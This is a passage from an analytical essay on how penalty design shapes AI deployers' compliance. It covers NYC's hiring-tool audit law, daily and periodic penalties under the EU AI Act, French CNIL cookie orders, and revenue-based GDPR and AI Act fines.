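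These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool's output replaces human judgment or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, that means the output outweighs every other factor or overrules a human decision. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and outsiders cannot see which employers the law covers. The study calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered its survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had complied by no longer using such tools for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, although the city had not yet brought any enforcement action.

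Published audits remained rare. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, though the law may not cover much of that software.

The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.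 Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

Timko and Schmidt explain that all 32 companies reviewed had already published audits. An employer that published nothing was therefore less likely to face a review than one that had at least tried to comply.

A rough calculation suggests that charging penalties by the day was not the main problem. It assumes that an annual audit costs $30,000 and that an employer that skips the audit uses its tool every day. The table compares the expected penalty at the two detection rates, assuming that each violation found represents one company that pays the full fine.

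| Fine for a year | City's rate (1 in 32) | State auditors' rate (17 in 32) |
|---|---|---|
| $136,875 | $4,277 | $72,715 |
| $547,500 | $17,109 | $290,859 |

Skipping the audit is cheaper at the city's rate, even with a penalty of $1,500 a day, but getting the audit is cheaper at the state auditors' rate, even with a penalty of $375 a day. The city's rate is probably too high for employers that published nothing, so they had even less incentive to get the audit.

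The law counts penalties for missing audits by the day and penalties for missing notices by the candidate. Among the 267 employers in the study that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published audits and 12 had published notices. If the daily count had been the problem, employers should have been more careful about notices. The comparison is imperfect because the students could not see notices that employers sent privately to applicants. Still, it fits the view that neither way of counting had much effect because employers did not expect anyone to check.

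Employers also had a reason to withhold an unfavorable audit, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost them more than the city's fine for not publishing. An audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, and auditors in a companion study described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

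The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, so an employer that publishes nothing may still face little risk of a penalty.

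### When an average breaks the rule

A daily penalty depends on identifying the days on which a firm broke the rule, but some rules aren't broken on any particular day. In the Hill Petroleum case, the rule limited the average amount of lead in a refinery's gasoline over each quarter. Hill exceeded the limit in eight quarters, and the penalty was $10,000 for each day of violation. The government counted every day in those quarters, 762 in all, and asked for $7.62 million. The judge counted one day per quarter and imposed $80,000.

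The judge reasoned that a refinery could exceed the quarterly average because of 20 bad days, even if its gasoline contained almost no lead on the other 70. Other courts had counted all 30 days when a company exceeded a monthly limit on water pollution, but the statute they applied set a maximum penalty, so they could still choose a smaller one. The $10,000 in Hill's case was mandatory. The judge admitted that $10,000 per quarter was a weak deterrent, but would not impose $900,000 per quarter without clear wording in the statute.

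Federal regulators later adopted such wording. A 1993 rule, which J. J. Keller (2023) reproduces, counts every day in an averaging period as a separate day of violation. It also makes $25,000 the maximum daily penalty rather than a fixed amount, so a court can take account of days when the limit was met.

The same question would arise if a legislature set a minimum average for an AI tool's accuracy or fairness. Suppose a hiring tool's impact ratio must average at least 0.8 over a 90-day quarter, with a penalty of $1,500 a day. A breach would cost $1,500 under the Hill ruling and $135,000 under the 1993 rule.

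The higher count gives the employer more reason to keep its quarterly average at 0.8 or above, but it does not restore the daily incentive to make a repair. If the ratio is 0.6 every day, the employer can avoid the penalty by repairing the tool by the end of day 45, since 45 days at 0.6 and 45 days at a perfect 1 average exactly 0.8. After that, no repair can bring the average up to 0.8, so the employer faces the penalty for all 90 days and has no financial reason to repair the tool until the next quarter begins. A legislature that wants to keep the daily incentive could require employers to meet a rolling average every day.

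### Errors that a firm finds late

A common objection to daily penalties is that they discourage firms from correcting their mistakes. A speaker in Canada's Parliament (openparliament.ca) gave the example of a company that finds an error in a report several months after issuing it. By correcting the report, the company provides evidence against itself. The speaker wanted to replace the daily fine with a higher one-time fine.

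Local Law 144 creates this problem for employers that audit late. The published audit summary must include the tool's distribution date, which the city's rules define as the date the employer began using it. An employer that publishes its first audit after two years of using a tool therefore reveals how long it went without one.

Suppose an error has lasted D days and the firm would otherwise leave it for another R days. Let k be the daily fine and c the cost of correcting the error. The chance of a sanction is p if the firm stays silent and q, which is higher, if it corrects the error openly. Correcting it now costs c + q·k·D in expectation, while silence costs p·k·(D + R). The firm corrects the error if

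D < (p·R − c/k)/(q − p).

A firm might face a fine of $1,000 for each day an error goes uncorrected and a $5,000 cost to correct it. If its chance of being sanctioned is 50% after a correction but only 2% if it stays silent for another 1,000 days, it will correct errors less than about 31 days old and hide older ones. Raising the daily fine barely helps, because it also raises the fine the firm can expect for the days before a correction. Even an enormous daily fine would not lead the firm to correct errors more than 42 days old.

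The objection therefore holds for errors that a firm finds late, as deployers often do. But a one-time fine would make the problem worse. Under a one-time fine of F, correcting an error costs c + q·F and staying silent costs p·F, so silence is always cheaper when correcting makes a sanction more likely. The daily fine at least gives the firm a reason to correct recent errors.

The problem is smaller when a firm can fix a violation without drawing attention to it. A lender that quietly corrects a wrong threshold in its software does not raise the chance of a sanction, so only the penalties for future days affect its decision. Sending 10,000 people notices it should already have sent would attract more attention, so the penalties for past days can still discourage the lender from doing so.

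Legislatures could start daily penalties when the firm discovers the error. In the example, the firm would then correct it at once, because a $5,000 correction would avoid $20,000 in expected penalties. But a firm that never tested its system would owe nothing for the days before someone else told it about the error, so it would have less reason to test. The Texas AI act instead gives firms a reason to test by protecting some defendants who discover their violations through their own testing.

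## Daily penalties that start only after an order

Under a per-day penalty, a firm that finds an old error may hide it, because correcting it can draw attention to all the days for which the firm already owes money. A periodic penalty payment avoids this problem because it starts only if the firm misses the deadline in an order, and it does not charge for earlier days. But this also means that the penalty gives the firm no reason to fix the error before an order arrives.

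### Waiting for the order

Suppose the law provides for periodic payments and no other penalty, and that each month there is a 2% chance that a regulator orders the lender to fix its wrongful denials. The lender plans to obey any order, so waiting does not save it the $200,000 repair, but it does postpone the bill. Let h be the monthly chance of an order, r the monthly cost of capital and c the cost of the repair. The present value of the postponed bill, meaning the sum that would cover it on average if the lender set the money aside today, is

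c·h/(h + r).

With a cost of capital of 1% a month, this is about $133,000, so the lender saves about $67,000 by waiting. The daily rate does not appear in the formula. The lender would still wait if a legislature raised the rate from $1,000 to $1 million, because it never expects to pay the penalty.

An order would take 50 months on average. By then the tool would have wrongly refused 1,000 people, costing them $20 million. More frequent inspections would shorten the delay, but they could not make waiting unprofitable. Even with a 50% chance of an order each month, the lender would save about $4,000 by waiting.

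The lender might act sooner if an order would force it to hurry. On these figures, it would make the repair now if a rushed one cost at least $100,000 more. Most laws also let regulators fine a firm for its past conduct, but a fine that doesn't grow with the length of the violation adds little urgency.

### Once the order arrives

After an order, the regulator knows about the violation and has a date on which to check. The chance of a sanction may rise from 2% to nearly 100%, so a much lower daily rate is enough. Waiting saves the lender $2,000 a month, or about $67 a day, and it will obey if it expects disobedience to cost more than that. The daily rate therefore has to exceed $3,333 if the chance of a sanction is 2%, but only about $67 if a sanction is nearly certain.

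An order also lets the regulator decide which repair comes first. If periodic payments were the only penalty, a regulator could make the deployer fix the wrongful denials before the missing notices by ordering only the first repair, with a penalty as low as $100 a day. But the regulator has to know about the denials, and 20 wrongly refused applicants a month are easier to overlook than 10,000 people without a notice.

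No daily penalty accrues during the time an order allows for compliance. If the lender has three months, the penalty gives it no reason to finish in one, even though the two extra months lead to 40 more wrongful denials.

### Article 75c of the EU AI Act

The European Union added periodic penalty payments to its AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new Article 75c gives the power to impose them to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text of the regulation, the Office can use the payments to make a company:

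- submit to an investigation or an inspection;
- answer a formal request for information, or give correct and complete answers during an inspection;
- take corrective action that the Office has ordered;
- keep a commitment that the Office has made binding; or
- comply with a decision that it has broken the Act.

A company can therefore owe money for withholding information even if the Office never shows that its AI system broke a rule. Daily penalties could help where a law penalizes missing records only once, as Colorado's might, because a lender would owe more for each day it withheld proof of 10,000 missing notices. They would not help if the lender had never kept the records.

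Two other provisions give a company some reason to act before an order. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and if the Office accepts them, it can close the case without finding a violation. The Office also loses its power to fine a company five years after a violation. For a continuing violation, the five years start only when the violation ends, so an earlier repair means the power to fine expires earlier. This time limit is probably a weak incentive, since the benefit is five years away.

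Each day's payment may not exceed 5% of the "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". It is unclear whether "average daily" applies to turnover as well as income. For a company with a turnover of €365 million a year, 5% of average daily turnover is €50,000. If the limit is instead 5% of annual turnover, it is €18.25 million a day, and the payments could add up to a year's turnover in 20 days. In the French version, also published by the European Union (2026), "average daily" describes only income, which supports the higher figure.

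The lower figure is still more likely to be what legislators meant. According to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, uses the same unclear wording for the largest platforms but sets the limit for other online services at 5% of average daily turnover or income. It would be odd to want a limit 365 times higher for one group than for the other, and Article 75c also requires payments to be proportionate.

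The payments run from a date the AI Office sets in its decision. Article 75c does not expressly require that date to come after the decision, but the Office would have trouble justifying an earlier one, because a charge for past days could not compel a company to do anything. Ireland's *Digital Services Act 2024* (Irish Statute Book, 2024), which covers online platforms, does rule out a start date before the regulator has given the company notice.

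**The companies covered.** Most deployers will never face these payments. The AI Office has exclusive power over two groups of AI systems. The first is systems based on a general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, and developed by the same company or group as the model. The second is AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. This power covers deployers of these systems only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking (roughly, the same business group) as the provider.

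The Office's power covers a company that develops a general-purpose model and screens its own job applicants with a tool it built on that model, but not a retailer that licenses the tool. An order against the developer could still change the tool the retailer uses. The regulation also leaves some systems provided by financial institutions to national supervisors, so a bank might fall outside the Office's power even if it built its own model. National authorities supervise other deployers, and each country's law determines whether those authorities can impose daily penalties.

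Even the covered companies have few deployer duties to break so far. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules on many high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026. The Office must publish its decisions on periodic payments, and it appears to have published none against an AI company by early December 2026. For now, evidence on how companies respond has to come from other laws.

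### The French cookie orders

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, often combines a fine for past conduct with an order and a daily charge for missing the order's deadline. In December 2020 it ordered Google to tell visitors to its French site about advertising cookies (small files that track what people do online) and how to refuse them. Google had three months to comply or it would owe €100,000 for each day of delay. Google met the deadline, according to the *Conclusions du rapporteur public* (2022), an opinion written for the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

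This left open how easy it had to be to refuse cookies. Visitors to Google's and Facebook's sites could accept cookies more easily than reject them. The CNIL pointed this out to Google in February 2021, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. On December 31, 2021, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million and gave them three months to correct the problem, according to DLA Piper's *France cookies new record sanctions for tech giants* (2022). The daily charge was again €100,000, and it applied separately to Google's American and Irish companies.

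Google began adding a "Reject all" button in April 2022, starting with YouTube in France. In *New cookie choices in Europe*, Google product manager Adhya (2022) wrote that the company had acted on "specific direction" from the CNIL and had needed to make major changes to its infrastructure. Facebook added an "only allow essential cookies" button, according to Arab News' *France closes ‘cookies’ case against Facebook* (2022).

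Google therefore took about 14 months to act after the warning but only three or four after the order. This is consistent with companies waiting for orders, but the order came with a €150 million fine, so the timing can't show how much the daily charge contributed. The warning also had consequences for Google. The CNIL treated the violation as deliberate partly because Google had not made corrections it had proposed earlier, according to Data Protection Report's *Rejecting cookies should be as easy as accepting cookies* (2022).

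The CNIL made similar orders against Microsoft's Irish company, over cookies on its search engine Bing, and against Voodoo, a French mobile game publisher that had tracked players for advertising without their consent. Microsoft made its changes within the three months allowed, according to the CNIL's *Closure of the injunction issued against MICROSOFT IRELAND OPERATIONS LIMITED* (2023). The CNIL's *Mobile games* (2023) reports that it closed the Voodoo order too.

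| Company | Date of order | Daily charge | Fine for past conduct | Days until the CNIL closed the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | December 7, 2020 | €100,000 | €100 million | 144 |
| Facebook | December 31, 2021 | €100,000 | €60 million | 192 |
| Google | December 31, 2021 | €100,000 for each of two companies | €150 million | 559 |
| Microsoft Ireland | December 19, 2022 | €60,000 | €60 million | 143 |
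| Voodoo | December 29, 2022 | €20,000 | €3 million | 196 |

The last column shows how long the regulator took to close each case, which can be much longer than the company took to comply.

A company has a reason to fix what an order names, but not to look for related problems. When the CNIL closed the Facebook case, it reserved the right to check later whether the site gave users clear and complete information about cookies. Google received a third order in September 2025, along with a €325 million fine for placing ads between Gmail users' emails and setting cookies when people created accounts, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *CNIL fines Google €325 million and Shein €150 million*. The CNIL (2026) closed that order on September 23, 2026. By then Google had satisfied the regulator on three orders in under six years, each about a different practice. Similarly, a lender ordered to send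 its missing notices may send them and never check for wrongful denials.

### Companies that held out

Clearview AI collects photographs of people from websites and sells access to a face-recognition search engine, mainly to police forces. It is closer to a developer than a deployer, but it is the only AI company among these cases. On October 17, 2022, the CNIL fined it €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it already had. Clearview had two months to comply and sent no proof of compliance, according to *Facial recognition* (2023), a notice from the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection regulators.

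On April 13, 2023, the CNIL charged Clearview another €5.2 million. That equals 52 days at the threatened rate of €100,000 a day, although 178 days had passed since the order. The company's head had said it had no clients or premises in France and was not subject to EU law, according to SecurityWeek.

The largest payments came from Microsoft. In March 2004 the European Commission ordered it to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. In July 2006 the Commission charged Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days, because the information was still incomplete. In February 2008 the Commission charged another €899 million, an average of about €1.8 million a day for 488 days, because Microsoft had asked unreasonable prices for the information. That period ended in October 2007, when Microsoft cut its prices sharply.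 An EU court later reduced the second payment to €860 million.

Meta also resisted an order in Norway for a time. In July 2023 the Norwegian data protection regulator temporarily banned it from using people's behaviour to target advertising at them without their consent. The regulator charged Meta 1 million kroner (roughly €90,000) a day from August 14. Meta asked an Oslo court to suspend the order and lost. The ban was due to expire on November 3, by which time the charge would have covered 82 days. On October 27, European regulators decided to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Three days later, Meta announced users in the area could pay for a version without advertising or consent to the free one. It had said in August that it intended to ask for consent, so the wider ban may have affected only the timing.

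4chan, an American message board, faced the lowest daily rate. In October 2025 Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, fined it £20,000 for not answering requests for information and added £100 a day for up to 60 days, at most £6,000 more. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyers had said it would not pay.

### Why some companies obey

An order gives a company a fairly simple choice each day. Let g be what it gains from another day of disobedience, k the daily charge, q the chance that the regulator can collect it, and v the expected cost of other consequences, such as a larger fine next time. A company that cares only about money obeys if

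q·k + v > g.

The size of the charge relative to the company's profit explains little by itself about how quickly the company complies. The CNIL (2025) put the 2024 profit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than $100 billion, or over $270 million a day. Two daily charges of €100,000 come to roughly 0.1% of that daily profit. Microsoft's daily charge of €1.5 million was about 5% of its daily profit in 2006, but Microsoft held out for years, while Google changed its cookie banner within months.

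The companies' gains from disobeying are a better comparison. Microsoft was protecting its position in the worldwide market for server software. Google stood to lose some advertising income in France by complying, though extending the button to the rest of Europe increased the cost. Neither company's gain is public, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Google also had reason to fear another fine, beyond the daily charges. Two charges of €100,000 a day come to €73 million a year, less than half of the fine it had just received. Its fines rose from €100 million in 2020 to €150 million in 2021 and €325 million in 2025. A company that disobeys an explicit order can hardly claim to have made an honest mistake, so it should expect a heavier fine next time. The daily charge may matter mainly because it signals that the regulator will return, rather than because of the amount.

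The AI Act would allow a much higher charge. Even on the lower reading of its limit, Alphabet could be charged about $48 million, which is 5% of its average daily revenue in 2024.

A daily penalty doesn't work, however high the rate, if the regulator can't collect it. Clearview had no premises or customers in France, and 4chan operated from the United States, so q was close to zero for both. A lender with local branches, bank accounts and a licence has assets the regulator can reach. A foreign company that offers an AI app online and has no European office is more like Clearview, so raising the rate would make little difference unless a court in its own country agreed to enforce the charge.

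**Clarity of the order.** An unclear order lowers q, because a company that thinks it might persuade a court that it has complied will expect to pay less. Anyone can see within seconds whether a website has a "Reject all" button, but Microsoft and the Commission could argue for years about whether technical information was complete and a price was reasonable.

An AI deployer's compliance is easy to check if the order is to send every refused applicant a notice within 30 days, but an order to make a model fair invites dispute unless the regulator specifies a test, such as a minimum ratio between two groups' selection rates. Article 75c allows the AI Office to discuss possible measures with a company before requiring them, which could make orders clearer. But those discussions take time, and no charge for disobeying an order can accrue until the Office has issued it.

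The order against Clearview may have been hard for even a willing company to carry out, because a photograph on the internet often doesn't indicate whether the person in it lives in France. If so, the difficulty of complying explains part of what looks like defiance.

These cases are too few and too unusual to show which explanation is right. They differ in several ways, and most of the orders came with a large fine. Most are also cases that a regulator chose to publicize. The CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) counts 78 fines in 2025, of which 27 came with an order, while GRC Report's *France’s Data Protection Authority Reports €486.8 Million in Fines During 2025* notes that the regulator made only ten of that year's decisions public. Small companies that obeyed quietly, or ignored an order without being penalized, are therefore likely to be missing. A collection of orders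 also cannot show how many companies left a violation in place because they never received an order, which is the delay that this design does least to prevent.

**The threat of a ban.** A ban can work where a daily charge is too low, because it removes the gain from disobeying. Suppose a company has an average turnover of €1 million a day and makes €80,000 a day in profit from an unlawful AI system. At the AI Act's lower limit of €50,000 a day, it would still gain €30,000 a day by disobeying. The AI Office can also restrict or prohibit a system, or order its withdrawal from the market, after notifying the national authority. If the Office can enforce a ban, the company loses the whole €80,000 a day and has a reason to fix the system even if it could easily afford the charge. The threat would have little effect on a company like Clearview, which said it had no French customers.

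## Penalties set as a share of revenue

A daily charge that would alarm a small lender can have little effect on a company as large as Alphabet. European legislators have tried to deter large firms by tying the maximum fine to revenue. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows fines of up to 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue. The AI Act allows up to 3% for breaches of most deployer duties and up to 7% for banned uses of AI.

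These percentages are ceilings. A firm that breaks the GDPR can owe much less than 4% of its revenue, because the GDPR has no minimum fine. In January 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta a total of €390 million over its legal grounds for personalized advertising, a case Zhou (2025) describes in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*. The fines came to roughly 0.35% of Meta's annual revenue of about $117 billion, less than a tenth of the maximum.

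### What Article 99 allows against deployers

The EU AI Act's *Article 99* sets maximum fines for three kinds of violation, each as a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide revenue. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for a banned use of AI, €15 million or 3% for breaking a deployer's transparency duties or its duties on high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

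Large firms face whichever amount is higher, while small and medium-sized firms face whichever is lower. The 2026 amendments extended the lower amount to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the small-firm category but are still of limited size. That extension does not cover penalties for banned uses.

| Firm | Annual revenue | Maximum for deployer duties | Share of revenue | Maximum for banned uses |
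|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | €20 million | €600,000 | 3% | €1.4 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | 3% | €35 million |
| Larger firm | €200 million | €15 million | 7.5% | €35 million |
| Larger firm | €1 billion | €30 million | 3% | €70 million |
| Larger firm | €100 billion | €3 billion | 3% | €7 billion |

Relative to revenue, the maximum penalty for breaching deployer duties is highest for firms just too big to qualify for the lower amount. The European Union justified the new category partly as a way to ease the transition for growing firms, but the maximum still jumps when a firm outgrows the category, only at a larger size. For a firm that leaves it with revenue of €150 million, the maximum rises from €4.5 million to €15 million.

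The tiers also give a deployer some reason to hide a violation. A lender with revenue of €1 billion risks a fine of at most €10 million for a misleading answer, which might conceal a violation that carries a fine of up to €30 million. If the authority discovers both, the lender could face both fines.

Article 99 of the Act sets maximum penalties for only some deployer duties. Article 27 requires lenders, among others, to assess how some high-risk systems could affect people's rights before using them. Article 99 sets no maximum for breaking that duty, so each member state sets the penalty.

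For a lender or employer, the main duties begin on December 2, 2027, after the 2026 delay, which the European Union blamed on late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Before that date, leaving a notice missing for another month adds nothing to a fine under those duties. A lender that needs two months for a repair could start in October 2027 and still be on time, though the GDPR already applies to the personal data it uses.

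The 2026 amendments also banned AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent. A deployer breaks this ban only if it uses AI for that purpose, so generating such an image by accident is not a violation. Under Minnesota's law, the penalty can be $500,000 for each use, but the EU maximum is the same for one unlawful image as for 3 million.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 sets a higher percentage than the GDPR. The competition regulator can fine a firm that breaks consumer law up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £300,000, whichever is more. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once revenue passes £3 million, compared with €500 million under the GDPR, so smaller firms face a maximum fine more in proportion to their size. Like the GDPR, the act sets a maximum but no fixed amount for each victim.

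### How regulators calculate a GDPR fine

The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) describe a five-step method. National regulators keep their discretion throughout and can skip steps that do not apply.

The regulator first decides which conduct it is punishing and whether several violations belong together. It then chooses a starting amount. The GDPR's lower tier, which includes weak data security, has a maximum of €10 million or 2% of revenue, whichever is higher. The upper tier, which includes using data without a legal basis, has a maximum of €20 million or 4%. Within each tier, the regulator classifies the violation by seriousness:

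- low: from zero to 10% of the maximum;
- medium: from 10% to 20%;
- high: from 20% to 100%.

Regulators judge seriousness by the number of people affected, the duration, the damage, the sensitivity of the data and whether the firm acted intentionally. The guidelines give no formula for combining these factors. In one hypothetical example, a telephone company passes on its customers' numbers for marketing without a legal basis. The violation is highly serious, even though the damage is mostly nuisance, because it affects 4 million people, lasts for years and continues against internal advice. An online shop that answers about 50 requests late each year commits a violation of low seriousness.

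Regulators can also count people whom a violation might have affected. In another example, hospital staff wrongly opened 16 patients' files, but poor access controls exposed at least 20,000. The regulator considers the 20,000, and even all 95,000 of the hospital's files. This gives a firm a reason to prevent a defect, but each later victim adds less to the penalty because the regulator may already have counted that person as potentially affected.

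In the second step, the regulator can also reduce the starting amount for a firm with revenue below €500 million. The table gives the resulting ranges for the upper tier.

| Annual revenue | Low seriousness | Medium seriousness | High seriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30 million | Up to €200,000 | €30,000–€400,000 | €60,000–€2 million |
| €200 million | Up to €1 million | €300,000–€2 million | €600,000–€10 million |
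| €1 billion | Up to €4 million | €4 million–€8 million | €8 million–€40 million |
| €100 billion | Up to €400 million | €400 million–€800 million | €800 million–€4 billion |

A small firm can still pay more than 4% of its revenue, because its legal maximum remains the fixed €20 million. The EDPB gives the example of a dating app with revenue of €500,000 that sold sensitive data. Reducing the starting amount to 0.25% of its original value leaves between €10,000 and €50,000, or 2% to 10% of the app's revenue.

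The third step adjusts the fine for the firm's other conduct. The regulator cuts a car-rental platform's fine from €260,000 to €225,000 because the platform helped customers replace compromised identity documents. It raises a credit rating agency's fine from €100,000 to €130,000 because the agency profited from unlawful fees. The regulator then checks the fine against the legal maximum and, finally, considers whether it is effective, proportionate and likely to deter. It can increase a fine that seems too weak, or reduce one that would destroy the firm.

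Revenue therefore affects the ceiling, the starting amount and the final check on proportionality. The regulator uses revenue from the year before its decision, not the year of the violation. If a firm's revenue grows from €1 billion to €3 billion during an investigation, its ceiling rises from €40 million to €120 million. This gives the firm no extra reason to repair a defect, because the ceiling rises whether or not the violation continues.

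### Several violations with one cause

Under the GDPR, when a firm breaks several provisions through the same or closely related uses of data, its total fine can't exceed the maximum for the gravest violation. The guidelines give the example of a data broker that collects shopping records without a legal basis, doesn't tell the people concerned, keeps no record of the activity and ignores requests for access. These failures fall under a single maximum because they are part of one plan.

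The regulator must still count each violation when it chooses the fine, so the second failure can add to the total, up to the ceiling. If the violations are unrelated, each can have its own ceiling. The EDPB describes an inspection that finds poor website security, missing information for employees and an unreported breach of suppliers' data. The firm gets three fines, and no single maximum applies to their sum.

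A repeated breach of one provision can also count as a single action, as when a firm sends unlawful marketing emails in several batches on the same day. Colorado, by contrast, counts one violation per consumer. If the lender's missing notices and wrongful denials both broke the GDPR and came from the same screening process, the lender could argue that a single cap on fines applies to both.

Article 99 of the AI Act has no matching rule. It requires authorities to consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same violation or the same activity, but it doesn't cap the combined total. A deployer whose tool breaks both laws could therefore, in principle, be fined twice.

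### Whose revenue counts

A group of companies might try to keep its maximum fine low by putting an AI tool into a small subsidiary. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in February 2025, in a case about ILVA, a Danish furniture retailer. ILVA was accused of keeping the data of 350,000 former customers in breach of the GDPR, according to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*. The prosecutor had sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner based on the revenue of ILVA's parent group, but a lower court had considered only ILVA's own revenue and imposed 100,000 kroner.

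The Court of Justice held that a corporate group's worldwide revenue can determine the maximum GDPR fine, as Pingen (2025) explains in *ECJ*. This is because the GDPR takes its concept of an "undertaking" from competition law, which can treat a parent and its subsidiaries as one economic unit. The actual fine must still be proportionate to the case. Pingen suggests that the ruling could also influence the AI Act because its penalties work similarly.

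The EDPB explains how regulators identify such a unit. If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, regulators can presume that it controls the subsidiary's conduct on the market unless the companies prove otherwise. If the parent owns less, regulators must show that it actually used its influence.

ILVA also shows that a fine may have little to do with the ceiling. The prosecutor sought about €201,000, according to activeMind.legal's *Group turnover as a benchmark for GDPR fines*. Even the lower of the GDPR's two fixed maximums is about 50 times as high. The fine sought came to 4.3 kroner (about €0.57) per customer, and the lower court imposed less than €0.04 per customer.

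### What another victim or month adds

A revenue-based ceiling lets a regulator impose a fine that a large firm will feel. That does not by itself make the firm repair anything sooner. Let M be the maximum fine after any reduction for the firm's size, p the chance of a sanction and Δs the share of M by which another month of delay would raise the fine. The month then adds

p·M·Δs

to the expected penalty. The statute determines M, but only the regulator's judgement determines Δs.

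In the lender example, now in euros and still with a 2% chance of a sanction, a month's delay must add more than €100,000 to the fine to outweigh the €2,000 saved by waiting. That €100,000 is 0.25% of the GDPR's €40 million ceiling for a lender with revenue of €1 billion, but only 0.0025% of the €4 billion ceiling for a firm with revenue of €100 billion.

Suppose a regulator raises the fine by 0.5% of the adjusted maximum for each month of delay. Another month would add €4,000 to the expected penalty for a firm with revenue of €1 billion, and €400,000 for a firm with revenue of €100 billion. Both firms would make the repair. A lender with revenue of €200 million might have an adjusted maximum of €6 million. Another month would then add only €600, so the lender would wait. Scaling by revenue gives large firms a stronger incentive to fix the same defect, if the regulator takes the extra month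 into account.

Regulators may also care more about proportional increases than absolute ones. Another 10,000 victims makes a violation look much worse if there were 10,000 before, but hardly changes the case if there were 4 million. Suppose each doubling of the number of victims raises the fine by 1% of the €40 million ceiling. For the lender's missing notices, the second month then adds €400,000 to the fine and the sixth adds about €105,000. The seventh adds only €89,000, which is too little to prompt a repair, so a lender that discovers the defect after six months would not fix it.

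A regulator can use its discretion to treat the lender's wrongful denials as more serious than its missing notices, because the guidelines and Article 99 both treat damage as a separate factor from the number of people affected.

But a deployer can't easily predict that ranking. The EDPB says its guidance need not let a firm calculate its exact fine, and regulators need not state the starting amount or the exact effect of each factor. Even a published decision may not show how much the last 10,000 victims or the last six months added to the fine.

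### Distortions from using revenue

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a firm gained or how much harm it did. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) identifies three distortions this causes in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high.

The first comes from ceilings based on total revenue. When such a ceiling limits the fine, a firm active in many markets can owe more than a specialist that committed the same violation in one of them. This could discourage firms from diversifying, though the economists doubted that it often did.

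The second comes from fines based on revenue in the affected market, which can push a cartel's price even higher. Let R(Q) be the revenue from selling Q units, c the cost of each unit, β the chance of a fine and φ the share of revenue that the fine takes. A cartel detected only at the end of its life expects to earn

(1 − βφ)·R(Q) − c·Q.

The cartel earns most when the revenue from one more unit equals c/(1 − βφ), rather than c as it would without the fine. The fine therefore works like a higher production cost, and the cartel responds by selling less at a higher price. In the economists' simulation, with a 40% chance of a fine equal to 30% of revenue, the price rises from 65 to about 67. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay, falls by 11%.

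The third distortion is that firms with thin profit margins pay more, relative to their profit, than firms with wide margins. Bageri and colleagues found that, among firms convicted in European cartel cases, revenue ranged from 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass to 117.4 times at Panasonic. One firm could therefore face a fine 20 times as large as another's for the same illegal profit.

The first and third distortions can easily arise with AI too. Suppose a supermarket chain and a software company use the same faulty hiring tool on the same number of applicants. The chain has revenue of €10 billion and a profit margin of 2%, so the AI Act's 3% ceiling is €300 million, or 150% of its annual profit. The software company has revenue of €1 billion and a margin of 30%, so its ceiling is €30 million, or 10% of its annual profit. Regulators can correct for this when they choose the fine,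 but the ceilings themselves differ tenfold for the same conduct.

The second distortion matters less. The GDPR and the AI Act use total revenue, so changing the price of one service would barely affect the ceiling. And if serving another customer costs almost nothing, as with some software, c is close to zero and the fine has almost no effect on the best price. Even where the fine does raise the price of a harmful AI service, the increase could mean fewer victims, whereas with a cartel the high price is itself the harm.

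### Fines that grow with the gains

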